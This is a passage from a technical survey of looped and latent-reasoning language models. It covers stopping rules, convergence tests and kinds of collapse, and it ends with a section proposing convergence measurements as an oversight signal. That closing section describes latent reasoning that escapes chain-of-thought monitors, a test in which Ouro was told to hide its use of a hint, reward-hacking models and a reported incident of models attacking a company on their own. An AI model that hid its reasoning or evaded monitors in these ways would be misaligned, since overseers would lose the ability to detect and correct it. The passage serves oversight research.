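Geiping and colleagues used settling as a stopping rule. The loop stops once the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities after the latest loop, p, and those after the previous loop, q, falls below 0.0005. This divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens in the vocabulary.

For a choice between two tokens, a shift from 50% to 52% gives a divergence of about 0.0008, so the loop continues, but a shift from 50% to 51% gives only 0.0002, and the loop stops. The rule therefore misses slow changes, because it stops the loop even if the probability would have risen by one percentage point in each of the next ten loops.

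Stopping early under this rule only slightly lowered Huginn's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, from 5.63 to 5.56. Geiping and colleagues call this a preliminary demonstration. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high school mathematics questions. Starting each token from the previous token's final state, instead of from noise, saved another one or two loops, but it would remove the independent random starts that make Huginn convenient for comparing runs.

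Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, compared the KL rule with two that use only the hidden state. They trained a small model based on GPT-2 with three separate loops inside it. The size of each update shrank quickly, usually within five to ten loops, but successive updates pointed in different directions, so the state seemed to spiral. They argued that a rule should check whether the update itself has stopped changing. They call this quantity acceleration:

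‖(z(k+1) − z(k)) − (z(k) − z(k−1))‖.

Their rule stops the loop when the acceleration stays below a threshold twice in a row.

| Rule | What must become small | Cost | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size | The latest change in the state | Low | Slow drift |
| KL divergence | The latest change in the output probabilities | Higher, because each check covers the whole vocabulary | Slow change in the probabilities, or a temporary favourite |
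| Acceleration | The difference between the last two changes in the state | Low | Drift at a constant speed |

Raising the acceleration threshold from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds and hardly changed perplexity. The KL rule also preserved quality but remained slower. The step-size rule was fast, but quality declined at thresholds above 0.001 and dropped sharply at 0.01.

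The reason for acceleration's advantage is less clear. In later checkpoints, the cosine between successive updates was about 0.5 to 0.65. If two updates have the same length s and a cosine of c, the difference between them has length s√(2 − 2c), which is between 0.84s and s for these values. Acceleration and step size would then be almost equal and cross the same threshold at nearly the same loop. The acceleration rule also required two hits in a row, while the step-size rule did not, which may explain part of the difference in quality.

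A small acceleration also doesn't mean the state has settled, as the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out. A loop that adds 0.01 to the state z at every step always has zero acceleration, but the state never stops moving. Pappone and colleagues tested one small model trained on 300 million tokens, compared with about 800 billion for Huginn, so their thresholds may not suit larger models.

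Rules based on the size of changes can also be too cautious, because a large change in the scores need not threaten the leading answer. Suppose three answers have scores of 5, 3 and 0, and later loops add 1, 0 and 3. The third answer gains 3 points on the second, which is more than the leader's original margin of 2, so a test based only on the size of the changes can't rule out a new winner. But the third answer started 5 points behind the leader, and the final scores are 6, 3 and 3.

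*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* measured how much depth a size-based stopping rule wastes in Huginn and Ouro. A calculation that accounts for which answers gained, and how far behind they were, identified a safe stopping point earlier by 22% to 34% of the total depth. This calculation needs the final scores, so it can't serve as a stopping rule itself. "Safe" here means only that the answer matches the final one, which may be wrong.

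### How the threshold affects the comparison

Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, tested stopping rules on Ouro with 8,517 multiple-choice questions that were not used to choose the thresholds. Ouro has an exit gate, a trained component that estimates after each loop whether to stop. Pagadala compared it with a new probe, a simple classifier trained to predict whether the current answer, correct or not, will stay the same through the fourth loop.

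Pagadala chose each method's thresholds on separate development questions, using a lenient rule and a strict rule. The lenient rule allowed accuracy to fall by up to one percentage point. The strict rule also required the upper end of a statistical estimate of the loss to stay within one point. The table shows the average share of the four loops that each method saved on three benchmarks.

| How Pagadala chose the threshold | Trained probe | Ouro's gate |
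|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| Strict | 23.9% | 18.6% |

The gate did better with lenient thresholds and the probe with strict ones, so the ranking of the signals depends on how their thresholds were set. The lenient thresholds also failed on new questions, where the loss exceeded one point in five of the six combinations of method and benchmark. These savings were calculated from stored runs of all four loops, not from measured running times.

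The trained probe did not clearly outperform a much simpler rule based on the KL divergence between successive answer distributions. Under the strict choice, it saved only 0.1 percentage points more than that rule (95% interval −0.4 to 0.7). On Social IQa, a benchmark of questions about social situations that Pagadala had not used to develop the probe, stopping early with the probe lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, while the gate stayed within the limit.

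Pagadala's setting also shows how little data some looped models provide. The model runs at most four loops, and a KL divergence compares two, so it can trigger an early stop only after the second or third loop. Four loops also give R-hat and Geweke's test almost no data.

### Answers that change late

An output can be stable for several loops and then change. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) decoded Huginn after each of 30 loops on 260 four-choice questions, presenting the options in 25 random orders. Usually, the probability was spread across the options at first, and then one option took the lead. On a question about how to classify starfish, the early favourite was "fish" and the final answer was "echinoderm".

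A run counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three loops in a row and another option later did the same and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances, and 52% of these switches ended at the right answer. A rule that stopped once the same option had led for three loops in a row would usually have stopped these runs too early. Multiplying the two figures suggests that it would have missed a later switch to the right answer in about 17% of all instances.

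Switches ended at a wrong answer 48% of the time, so a late change is not reliable evidence of correction. Cui and Ye report that instances with backtracking had 34% higher accuracy than those without. If the 34% is a relative difference, and instances with backtracking were right about 52% of the time, the others were right about 39% of the time. The comparison doesn't show that switching caused the higher accuracy, because the questions that led to switches may have differed in other ways.

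In 72% of switches, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%, but their percentages for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so one in three seems a fairer baseline. The pattern is still strong and suggests that Huginn often begins with a superficial match.

Huginn took 54% more loops to reach a steady output when a question's wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. An output counted as steady once the KL divergence was at most 0.01 for three loops in a row, a threshold 20 times looser than Huginn's own stopping rule. Because only the wrong options differed, this is good evidence that harder choices delay settling.

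With the right answer removed, the probabilities remained spread out for all 30 loops. A stopping rule might not detect this. If the output stayed at 25% for each option, its KL divergence from one loop to the next would be zero. A monitor would have to track how uncertain the output is as well as whether it is changing.

The decoded output also depends on the layer and the decoder. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, applied two decoders to each of the four layers in Huginn's loop while the model did simple arithmetic. The first converted the state directly into token scores, and the second passed it through Huginn's final two layers beforehand. From the fourth layer's output, the direct decoder produced unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the second produced digits. From the first layer, the direct decoder produced mostly numbers, while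 the second produced words such as "answer" and "clarification".

Cui and Ye decoded only the outputs of complete loops, using the model's own final layers, the combination that gave sensible results in the arithmetic study. Someone who compared decoded outputs from different layers could mistake a change in readability for a change in the answer.

Lu and colleagues also looked for step-by-step calculation. In a problem such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that worked through the steps should favour the intermediate result, 6, before the final one, 7. They found no such order in 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly. Both numbers rose quickly in the early loops, with the final result generally ahead, but in most examples the order briefly reversed around the sixth loop. Huginn may therefore compare options already in the text without carrying out a sequence of calculations in its hidden state.

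### Models trained to settle

Unlike Huginn, the Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* are designed to settle. A conventional backbone network makes a first guess at the output, and a smaller network refines it until the residual, divided by the norm of the state, falls below a tolerance. The training loss is computed from the model's predictions at the resulting near-fixed point.

In a 60-million-parameter test version of the Attractor Model, 99.7% of tokens converged before the maximum number of updates, after 8.4 updates on average. This depended on feeding the first guess back into the loop at every update. When the first guess served only as the starting point, 12.4% of tokens converged, and perplexity rose from 34 to 52. In models that started from random noise, 78.9% of tokens converged, but these models were trained separately, so the figure doesn't show how a single Attractor Model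 would respond to restarts.

Some versions also speed up convergence by combining several recent states to calculate the next one. The latest state alone then no longer determines the next one, so treating the loop as a Markov chain would require including those recent states in the chain's state.

At 770 million parameters, an Attractor Model predicted text better (perplexity 12.1) than a Parcae model (12.5) or an ordinary model (13.1). Parcae improved until about its eighth loop, whereas the Attractor Models did best after one update, and the backbone's initial guess was already almost as good. *Solve the Loop* calls this equilibrium internalization, meaning that the backbone learns during training to produce a state close to the fixed point.

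This makes convergence a weak signal. If the state is near its fixed point before the loop begins, a small residual doesn't show whether any reasoning took place in the loop. Testing for collapse by removing the loop and checking whether the answer changes could also raise a false alarm, since the useful computation has moved into the backbone.

### Whether settling produces right answers

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* assumes that a stable fixed point marks the end of reasoning. Even if it does, observation can show only that fixed points and correct answers occur together, not that one causes the other. An easy question may lead to both a quick fixed point and a right answer, even if the fixed point contributes nothing to the answer.

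Huginn's latent states often converge without leading to a correct answer. When Lu and colleagues made it answer GSM8K problems directly, without written steps, its accuracy was 4.9% after 32 loops, 4.7% after 64 and 4.6% after 256. With written steps, its accuracy was 24.9% under strict marking and 38.1% under lenient marking. *A Mechanistic Analysis* reports that nearly all of Huginn's tokens reached fixed points on GSM8K text. The two studies used different prompts, so their results can't be combined to show how often Huginn converges but answers wrongly. Still, if almost every token converges, convergence can't do much to distinguish the 5% of answers that are right from the rest.

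Settling does not appear to be necessary either, since Ouro answers questions after four loops with a state that is still drifting.

Comparing short runs with long ones doesn't isolate the effect of settling. Huginn's accuracy on direct answers rose from 3.1% at four loops to 4.9% at 32, but the gain could come from the state becoming more settled or from the model doing eight times as much computation. The Parcae experiment with a fixed ρ is closer to a causal test because the researchers controlled stability. It showed that stability protects text prediction beyond the trained number of loops, but it did not measure whether a settled state makes an answer to a reasoning problem more likely to be right.

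The clearest intervention is still the one by Park and Rusch, who removed the side-to-side flipping from a puzzle solver's state near a solution. Their theory predicts that the component that shrinks most slowly determines how long the whole state takes to settle. For example, if each update multiplies the flipping by 0.9 and everything else by 0.5, the state needs about 66 updates to reach a thousandth of its starting distance from the point where it settles, compared with about 10 without the flipping. The measured reduction in updates closely matched their predictions. In those runs the answer was already right before the state settled, so settling could not have produced it.

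The work described here includes no language-model experiment that changes only whether the state settles, while keeping the question, weights and number of loops the same, and then compares the answers. *A Mechanistic Analysis* leaves open whether stable behaviour helps reasoning or restricts it.

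## Studies of collapse in continuous-thought and looped models

A loop's state can stop changing because the loop has finished, or because it has lost the information it should carry. Researchers have documented at least four kinds of loss. The states of different tokens can become identical, the model can learn to ignore the loop, a mixture of candidate thoughts can shrink to one, and the latent states can stop influencing the answer. None of these studies appears to have computed R-hat, so this section infers what convergence tests would show from how the tests work.

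### Token states that become identical

Huginn trained successfully on the third attempt. In the first, the training loss soon stopped improving. Geiping and colleagues found that the correlation between the hidden states of different tokens had quickly risen to 1.0, so the model produced the same state for every token in a text. They attribute this to the initial weights. Each pass through the loop mixed the tokens a little more, until their states were identical.

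For example, suppose a text has three tokens with the inputs 1, 2 and 6, and each update moves every token's state halfway to the average input, 3. The differences between tokens halve at every update, and all three states approach 3 from any start. The residual becomes tiny and restarted runs agree, as they would in a healthy loop. Detecting the collapse requires comparing tokens within the same text, because different texts can still end in different states. A text with the inputs 4, 5 and 9, for instance, would end at 6.

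In a real model, the common state might instead depend on the random start. Restarted runs would then disagree and R-hat would be high, but a loop with several attractors would look the same. The token correlation is a more direct check and needs states from only one run.

### A loop that the model ignores

In the second attempt, Geiping and colleagues rescaled the token embeddings, changed the normalisation, and replaced the simple addition of state and input with a learned layer. The token correlation again rose close to 1.0 but fell after about 150 training steps. But perplexity was now the same whether the model made one pass or 32, because the model had learned early in training to ignore the state it received from the previous pass.

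If an update ignores the state, its output depends only on the input x, so every pass produces the same vector g(x). After the first pass, the residual is exactly zero, runs from any starting point coincide, and R-hat is 0/0. The loop would therefore pass both a restart experiment and the control that compares inputs.

The third run restored the original normalisation arrangement and used a lower learning rate. The finished model clearly depends on its loop. When it wrote out its steps and its answers were marked strictly, it solved none of the GSM8K problems after one pass through the loop and 34.8% after 32 passes.

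A looped model can also stop using its later loops by always exiting early. In *Closing the Loop*, Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues (2026) trained a four-loop model with an exit gate like Ouro's. The training loss weights each loop's predictions by the gate's probability of stopping there. If the gate learns to stop after the first loop, the later loops receive almost no training signal, and the model trains as an ordinary one-pass model. To counter this, a penalty of strength β pushes the gate towards using all four loops equally.

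Without a gradual warm-up of the learning rate, the gate collapsed to the first loop at three of the four values of β tested. At β = 0.10 and 0.15 it recovered within about 1,000 training steps, but at 0.05 it was still collapsed when the run was stopped at step 2,267. The collapse was not visible in the training loss, which at step 2,000 was 2.38 in the collapsed run and 2.36 and 2.39 in the two that had recovered.

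The gain from each loop is more informative than the gate's exit probabilities. In the final model, which used a warm-up and β = 0.15, accuracy on GSM8K was 60.7% after one loop, 76.5% after two, 81.6% after three and 83.3% after four. On MATH, a set of harder problems, the fourth loop added only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. In an eight-loop run, the gate spread its exits evenly over loops four to eight, even though the last four loops changed the loss by about 0.01 or less.

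A zero gain from later loops doesn't prove collapse, because a healthy loop may have already converged. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a small looped model in which the KL divergence between successive outputs fell from 0.39 at the second loop to 0.0000085 by the sixteenth. Stopping each token once its output was stable took 4.94 loops on average and matched the quality of running eight loops for every token. The late loops contributed nothing, but the early ones changed the output substantially. Telling convergence from collapse therefore requires measuring the gain from the first loop onwards. Even this would misjudge the Attractor Models, because their backbone learns to start the loop close to its fixed point.

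A model's design is not enough to rule out collapse. Huginn needed "sandwich" normalisation, which rescales the state before and after each part of a layer. But when Marchenko and colleagues used it in their 24-layer loop, the training loss stuck at about 7.4, compared with 1.98 for Ouro's arrangement. Passing the check once is not enough either. During reinforcement learning on a larger model, the gate's probability of stopping at the last loop fell from 0.29 to about 0.03.

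### Mixtures that shrink to one candidate

Some methods try to keep several lines of thought open by feeding a blend of words back into the model. In Soft Thinking, the next input is an average of all the word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) studied why pretrained models tend to lose such blends.

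In one test, Backour combined the embeddings of three words with obvious colours, such as half "blood" and a quarter each of "grass" and "sky", and asked the model what colour the result was. A model that preserved the blend would answer red with probability 50%, and green and blue with 25% each. Over six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the probability of red averaged 99.5%.

To find out how much of the distortion comes from the architecture and how much from training, Backour compared eight trained models with untrained copies that had random weights. The test used 1,000 questions with blends of two words. If h(w) is the hidden state when the first word has weight w, the weight that survives is

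α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²,

which measures how far h(w) lies along the line from the second word's state to the first word's. The score in the table is 1 if α(w) always equals w, and 0 if the state jumps from one word to the other at w = 0.5.

| Model | Trained | Untrained copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
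| Gemma-4-31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The architecture alone distorts the blend, and training makes the distortion much worse, especially in larger models.

A further source of collapse would remain even if the network transmitted every blend perfectly. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, and feeding the result back repeats the effect at every step. Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and A has weight w. Let u = 2w − 1, so that u is 1 for pure A, 0 for an equal blend and −1 for pure B. Backour shows that

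u(t+1) = tanh((b + L·u(t)) / 2).

Here b is any preference that both candidates share for the next step, and L measures how differently they rank the possible successors. When b is 0, the slope of this function at u = 0 is L/2, so a small imbalance grows if L is above 2 and shrinks if it is below 2. At L = 2, each candidate on its own would give its successor about 88% of the probability split between the two successors.

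With L = 4, a 60/40 blend becomes 69/31 after one step and 97/3 after four. With L = 1, it becomes 55/45 and then about 51/49. Both cases lose information, because the minority candidate vanishes above the threshold, while 70/30 and 30/70 blends both end at 50/50 below it.

Backour measured L over 50 steps in two trained models and found it mostly above 2, with b much smaller. Dividing the measured values by a temperature moved the system from one behaviour to the other at around L = 2. The second result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Backour applied the formula itself to the measured values, which largely determined where the threshold would fall.

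A convergence test would give very different results for the two outcomes. Suppose one run starts at 60/40 and another at 40/60. With L = 4, they end near 98/2 and 2/98, so the residual vanishes but the runs disagree and R-hat becomes very large. With L = 1, both end at 50/50, so the residual vanishes and the runs agree completely. Statisticians want a sampler's results not to depend on its starting point, but here the starting blend is the information the loop was supposed to keep.

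Feeding in a known blend of candidates and checking which survive shows the loss directly. This test can't show whether dropping a candidate was a mistake, since a model that has found the right answer should drop the others, and Backour did not measure the effect on answers. Coconut avoids repeatedly converting to probabilities by feeding back its hidden state, but Backour notes that its benefits still vary by task.

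### Latent states that stop carrying the reasoning

In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) followed Coconut through its training on the ProsQA logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists statements such as "Every lempus is a rorpus" and offers two possible answers. For 405 of the 500 test puzzles, they were able to change one statement so that the other answer became correct, and they confirmed the change with a search program. Their main measure, counterfactual responsiveness, is the share of originally correct answers that switch to the new correct answer after the edit.

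Between epochs 11 and 20, when continuous thoughts were replacing the second and third written steps, accuracy on the original puzzles rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Over the same period, responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%, meaning the model more often repeated its old answer after a puzzle's correct answer had changed.

The largest drop came in the first epoch after the third written step disappeared. When Jin and colleagues postponed that change by six epochs, the drop also came six epochs later, which suggests that it resulted from losing the written step and not simply from longer training. Late in training, the model got 96.8% of puzzles right when an edit left the answer unchanged, but only 20.9% of the same puzzles when an edit changed it, so edits in general did not confuse it.

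They also replaced all the latent states with random vectors of the same length. Early in training this changed 13.9% of the answers, and by epoch 48 it changed none. A monitor that relied on agreement between normal and perturbed runs would have recorded an improvement from about 86% to 100% while the latent states were losing their influence on the answers.

This loss does not occur on every task. Jin and colleagues trained separate models on two versions of GSM8K. During training, the share of answers changed by random replacement fell from 31.6% to 10.1% for the model that chose between two answers, but rose from 64.1% to 87.4% for the model that had to produce the number itself.

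In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed the continuous thoughts from trained models and found a similar difference between tasks. They also tested CODI, which uses a model's written reasoning to train its continuous thoughts, and a control that replaces the thoughts with learned filler tokens.

| Model | ProsQA, normal | ProsQA, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, normal | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
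|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Aswal and colleagues report that thoughts with little influence on the answer often barely changed from one step to the next. A small residual may therefore indicate that the latent steps have little effect on the answer.

Training can partly prevent the loss. In a shortened version of the ProsQA training, Jin and colleagues trained each continuous thought to predict the concept that the written step it replaced would have reached, which raised final responsiveness from 10% to 30%. In their main comparison, a model that wrote out its steps reached 72.5%.

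### Why agreement cannot separate collapse from settling

Two studies found nearly identical latent states but interpreted them in opposite ways. *VITAL* (2026) trained a medical image model with a latent loop. When the model was trained only on the final task, its states at different steps had cosine similarities above 0.97, and the study calls such a loop "effectively a no-op". In *Render-of-Thought*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained latent vectors to match the embeddings of pictures of written reasoning. The later vectors in a sequence also had similarities close to 1.0, but Wang and colleagues believe the model had finished its reasoning in the earlier ones.

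The similarity alone doesn't show which interpretation is right, but changing the number of latent vectors gives some evidence for the second. On a version of GSM8K, Wang and colleagues' model got 1.9% of answers right with eight vectors, 11.4% with 16 and 37.8% with 32. A version trained to answer without any reasoning got 26.2%, so the vectors appear to help. The very low scores for short sequences may be partly because the model was forced to answer at an unfamiliar point.

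The table lists the likely readings for each kind of collapse. The R-hat column is for long runs with a little noise in every update, and the residual column is for runs without noise.

| What is lost | R-hat | Residual | Agreement across starts | What would reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between tokens | Near 1 if the input determines the common state | Small | Complete in the same case | Correlation between tokens' states |
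| Use of the loop | Near 1 | Zero after one pass | Complete | Gain per loop, from the first loop onwards |
| The blend of candidates | High if starts favour different candidates and L is above 2, otherwise near 1 | Small | Split or complete | Feeding in a known blend |
| Influence on the answer | Depends on how the starts are perturbed | Often small | Answers agree | Replacing the states, or editing the question |

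*Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) plotted Coconut's latent vectors for 20 problems and found that they came together at nearly the same point after two steps, although a three-dimensional plot can hide differences in the remaining dimensions. The control that compares inputs would detect this kind of collapse.

Replacing the latent states is the most direct test of whether they affect the answer, but the result depends on the replacement. In a CODI model with about a billion parameters, Jin and colleagues changed 36.9% of answers by setting the latent states to zero, but only 1.4% by using random vectors of the original length and 0.4% by using average states. Zeros may have had a larger effect because they are unlike the model's usual states. States from a closely related problem are a fairer replacement. When Jin and colleagues exchanged all of Coconut's latent states between original and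 edited puzzles, only two of 2,430 answers changed.

*Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) likewise found that perturbing Coconut's latent tokens had little effect, and described them as placeholders. Aswal and colleagues caution that if a model gives the same answer after its thoughts are removed, this does not prove that it ignores them when they are present, because it may have several routes to that answer. On ProsQA, however, they found that restoring the original thoughts after corrupting the rest of the computation did nothing to recover the original answer.

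### When extra latent steps undo a right answer

Latent steps that influence the answer can make it worse. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, decoded an answer after every latent step in six small models based on Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT, which adds supervision of the latent steps. These models normally take a fixed number of steps, and some answers that were right at an earlier step were wrong by the last. A CODI model got 42.1% of GSM8K problems right after all six steps. Choosing the best stopping point for each problem in hindsight would have given 47.0% with an average of 4.37 steps.

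Other studies found the same rise and fall in accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy peaked at 37.8% with 32 latent vectors and fell to 32.1% with 256. In Li, Wang and colleagues' *LaTER* (2026), a language model takes latent steps before writing out its reasoning. With a fixed number of latent steps, accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked at 63.3% at about 50 to 60 steps and then declined.

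Chen and colleagues base their stopping method on what they call remaining progress. Let G(t) be the chance of a right answer if the model stops after step t, and let K be the maximum number of steps. Remaining progress is

Ω(t) = (highest G from step 1 to K) − (highest G from step 1 to t).

Suppose G is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 over six steps. Remaining progress is 0.3 after the second step and zero from the third step on. The rise from 0.6 to 0.7 at the fifth step doesn't count, because it only recovers part of an earlier loss.

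Future accuracy can't be measured while the model is running, so a small separate program estimates Ω from the latent states, the confidence and stability of the current answer, and recent changes in them. The method makes this estimate once, partway through the run, and ranks it against a set of reference estimates. The higher the rank, the more of the remaining steps the model runs. For example, if three steps remain and the default is to use half of them, an estimate higher than 90% of the reference set gives the model 2.7 more steps on average.

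The method's largest accuracy gain was with Coconut on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose 7.2 percentage points, from 71.7% to 78.9%. Coconut's latent computation fell by 11.0%. The largest reduction in latent computation, 29.0%, was in a SIM-CoT model whose accuracy rose by 0.5 to 3.5 points. On GSM8K, no model gained more than 2.3 points.

A convergence test measures whether the state is still changing, whereas an estimate of remaining progress predicts whether further steps could produce a better answer than any so far. Chen and colleagues found that the state may keep changing substantially while the model only reshuffles existing candidate answers, in which case a convergence test would let the loop run too long. The test would also stop the loop too early on a plateau like those in HRM's Sudoku runs.

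Li and colleagues' model leaves the latent phase when its uncertainty about the next word rises above a threshold, or when the most likely next word is a stop marker. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, this raised accuracy from 70.0% with written reasoning alone to 73.3%, with 32% fewer tokens. The set has only 30 problems, so the gain is one problem. A single threshold also works poorly for some problems, because the scale of the uncertainty varied more than tenfold between them.

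Chen and colleagues compared remaining progress with a convergence signal, the relative change in the latent state between steps. At the same average number of steps, remaining progress gave higher accuracy in all six comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 1.7 points. Confidence in the current answer did better than remaining progress in three of the six. On GSM8K, none of the signals beat running the full number of steps in this comparison. The estimator of remaining progress also needs training on problems with known answers, separately for each model and task, whereas anyone with access to the latent states can measure how much they change.

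## Convergence measurements as oversight signals

Anyone who can read a model's latent states can measure how much they change. Overseers have reason to want such measurements because latent loops take away the written reasoning they now rely on. Most reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers run automated monitors that read it and flag signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

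*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. First, hard tasks require a model to write. In an ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, results from late layers can return to early layers only as written words, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. Second, models tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. For example, models that exploited flaws in their training rewards have written "Let's hack".

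Ordinary models still do much of their reasoning in text. When *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the models' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

A latent loop lets results from late layers return to the early layers without first being written as text. Korbak and colleagues warn that latent reasoning models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words. They suggest that developers consider this before adopting such a design and explain their decision in the model's published safety report.

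### The dispute over recurrent depth

The warning became topical in September 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that Pachocki defended the model by saying its depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth means how far a model can compute before it has to write something down. GPT-4 could do little in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write out much of its reasoning.

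This did not satisfy the critics. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to an incident in July in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways to reconstruct what had happened. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

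OpenAI became more pessimistic about monitoring written reasoning during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring. In April, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that better base models and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. It concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

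The November post also mentions actions and activations, a model's internal numbers, as things to monitor. Latent states are activations, so measuring their convergence would be a form of activation monitoring. On December 5, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that both OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

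*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) examines the separate question of whether loops make the remaining text less revealing. Ouro answered questions in which the user guesses the right answer, and in some tests it was told to hide its use of the guess. Another model then read the reasoning and judged whether it revealed that use. The score compares how often this monitor noticed with how often the guess must have changed Ouro's answer.

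When told to hide the guess, the smaller Ouro model's score fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight on logic questions, and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. Scores stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Ouro's designers trained it with four loops, so a model trained with eight may not show the same drop.

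Latent reasoning may also add to written reasoning without displacing it, as nostalgebraist argued in a comment on Arike's *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025). GPT-4 could presumably solve some problems in one step that GPT-3.5 could solve only in writing, but people gave GPT-4 harder problems rather than having it write less. Huginn fits this view so far, since it solves far more GSM8K problems when it writes out its steps.

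Arike answered that, among equally capable models, developers should still prefer the one that can do the least in a single step, because it has less room to form a deceptive plan that nobody can read. So even if nostalgebraist is right, a looped model does some reasoning that a text monitor can't see, and a convergence monitor could run alongside the text monitor.

### Building a monitor

The design below is a proposal assembled from measurements described earlier, and nobody appears to have tested the whole of it. It suits Huginn best, because Huginn already starts from random states. For each question, the overseer would:

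1. run the loop from four random starts for 32 passes each, saving the last two states of every run at the same layer;
2. calculate how much each state changed in the last pass, and compare the final states and decoded answers across the four runs;
3. combine these measurements into a score and compare it with a threshold chosen beforehand;
4. act if the score is above the threshold.

Detecting collapse also requires the control that compares inputs and a test that swaps latent states between questions. The control could run once for each new version of the model, on 20 questions that differ in a detail that decides the answer.

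The threshold has to be set using held-out questions, which have known answers and played no part in designing the score. An overseer who accepts alarms on 5% of right answers could collect 1,000 held-out questions that the model answers correctly and set the threshold so that 50 of them score above it. On new questions of the same kind, the false-alarm rate would probably be between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With 50 questions instead of 1,000, that range would be more than four times as wide. If the new questions are of a different kind, the threshold may fail altogether, as some of Pagadala's thresholds did.

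The right response to an alarm depends on which measurement triggered it. If all four states are still changing, more passes may help. If the runs have settled on different answers, more passes probably won't help, and the overseer could switch to another method, such as making the model write out its steps. When a mistake would have serious consequences, the overseer could send the question to a human reviewer, who can't read the vectors and would have to check the answer independently. Repeating the run until it raises no alarm would introduce a bias, as does stopping a sampler as soon as it passes its convergence test. A fixed limit on retries reduces this bias.

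Restarts account for most of the computation. One Huginn run takes 132 layers per token. The first two layers need to run only once, so four starts take 2 + 4 × 130 = 522 layers per token, almost four times as many. Running the starts in parallel saves time but not computation.

| Check | Extra computation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the last pass | Almost none | Read the hidden states |
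| One further pass | 4 layers on top of 132 in Huginn (3%), or 48 on top of 192 in Ouro-2.6B (25%) | Read the states and set the number of passes |
| Four random starts | About three more runs per question | Set the starting state, and read the states or answers |
| Control that compares inputs | 80 runs per model version, for 20 questions with four starts each | Set the starting state and read the states |
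| Swapping states between questions | At least one run per swap | Read and overwrite the states |

An overseer could save computation by restarting only the runs that changed a lot in the last pass. If these are 10% of all runs, the average falls from about four runs per question to 1.3. However, a run that has settled on a wrong answer changes very little, so the overseer would never do the restarts that might have exposed the error.

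A developer has all the access listed in the table, and a customer who sees only text has none of it. The customer could ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but the differences would partly reflect the random choice of words. Outside researchers can work with open models, though they have few to choose from. Wang and colleagues found Ouro to be the only open family that reasons well and lets the user vary the number of loops, but it has no random start. They also tried Huginn, which rarely made meaningful use of the guesses and did not reliably follow instructions to hide them.

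### How many alarms would be right

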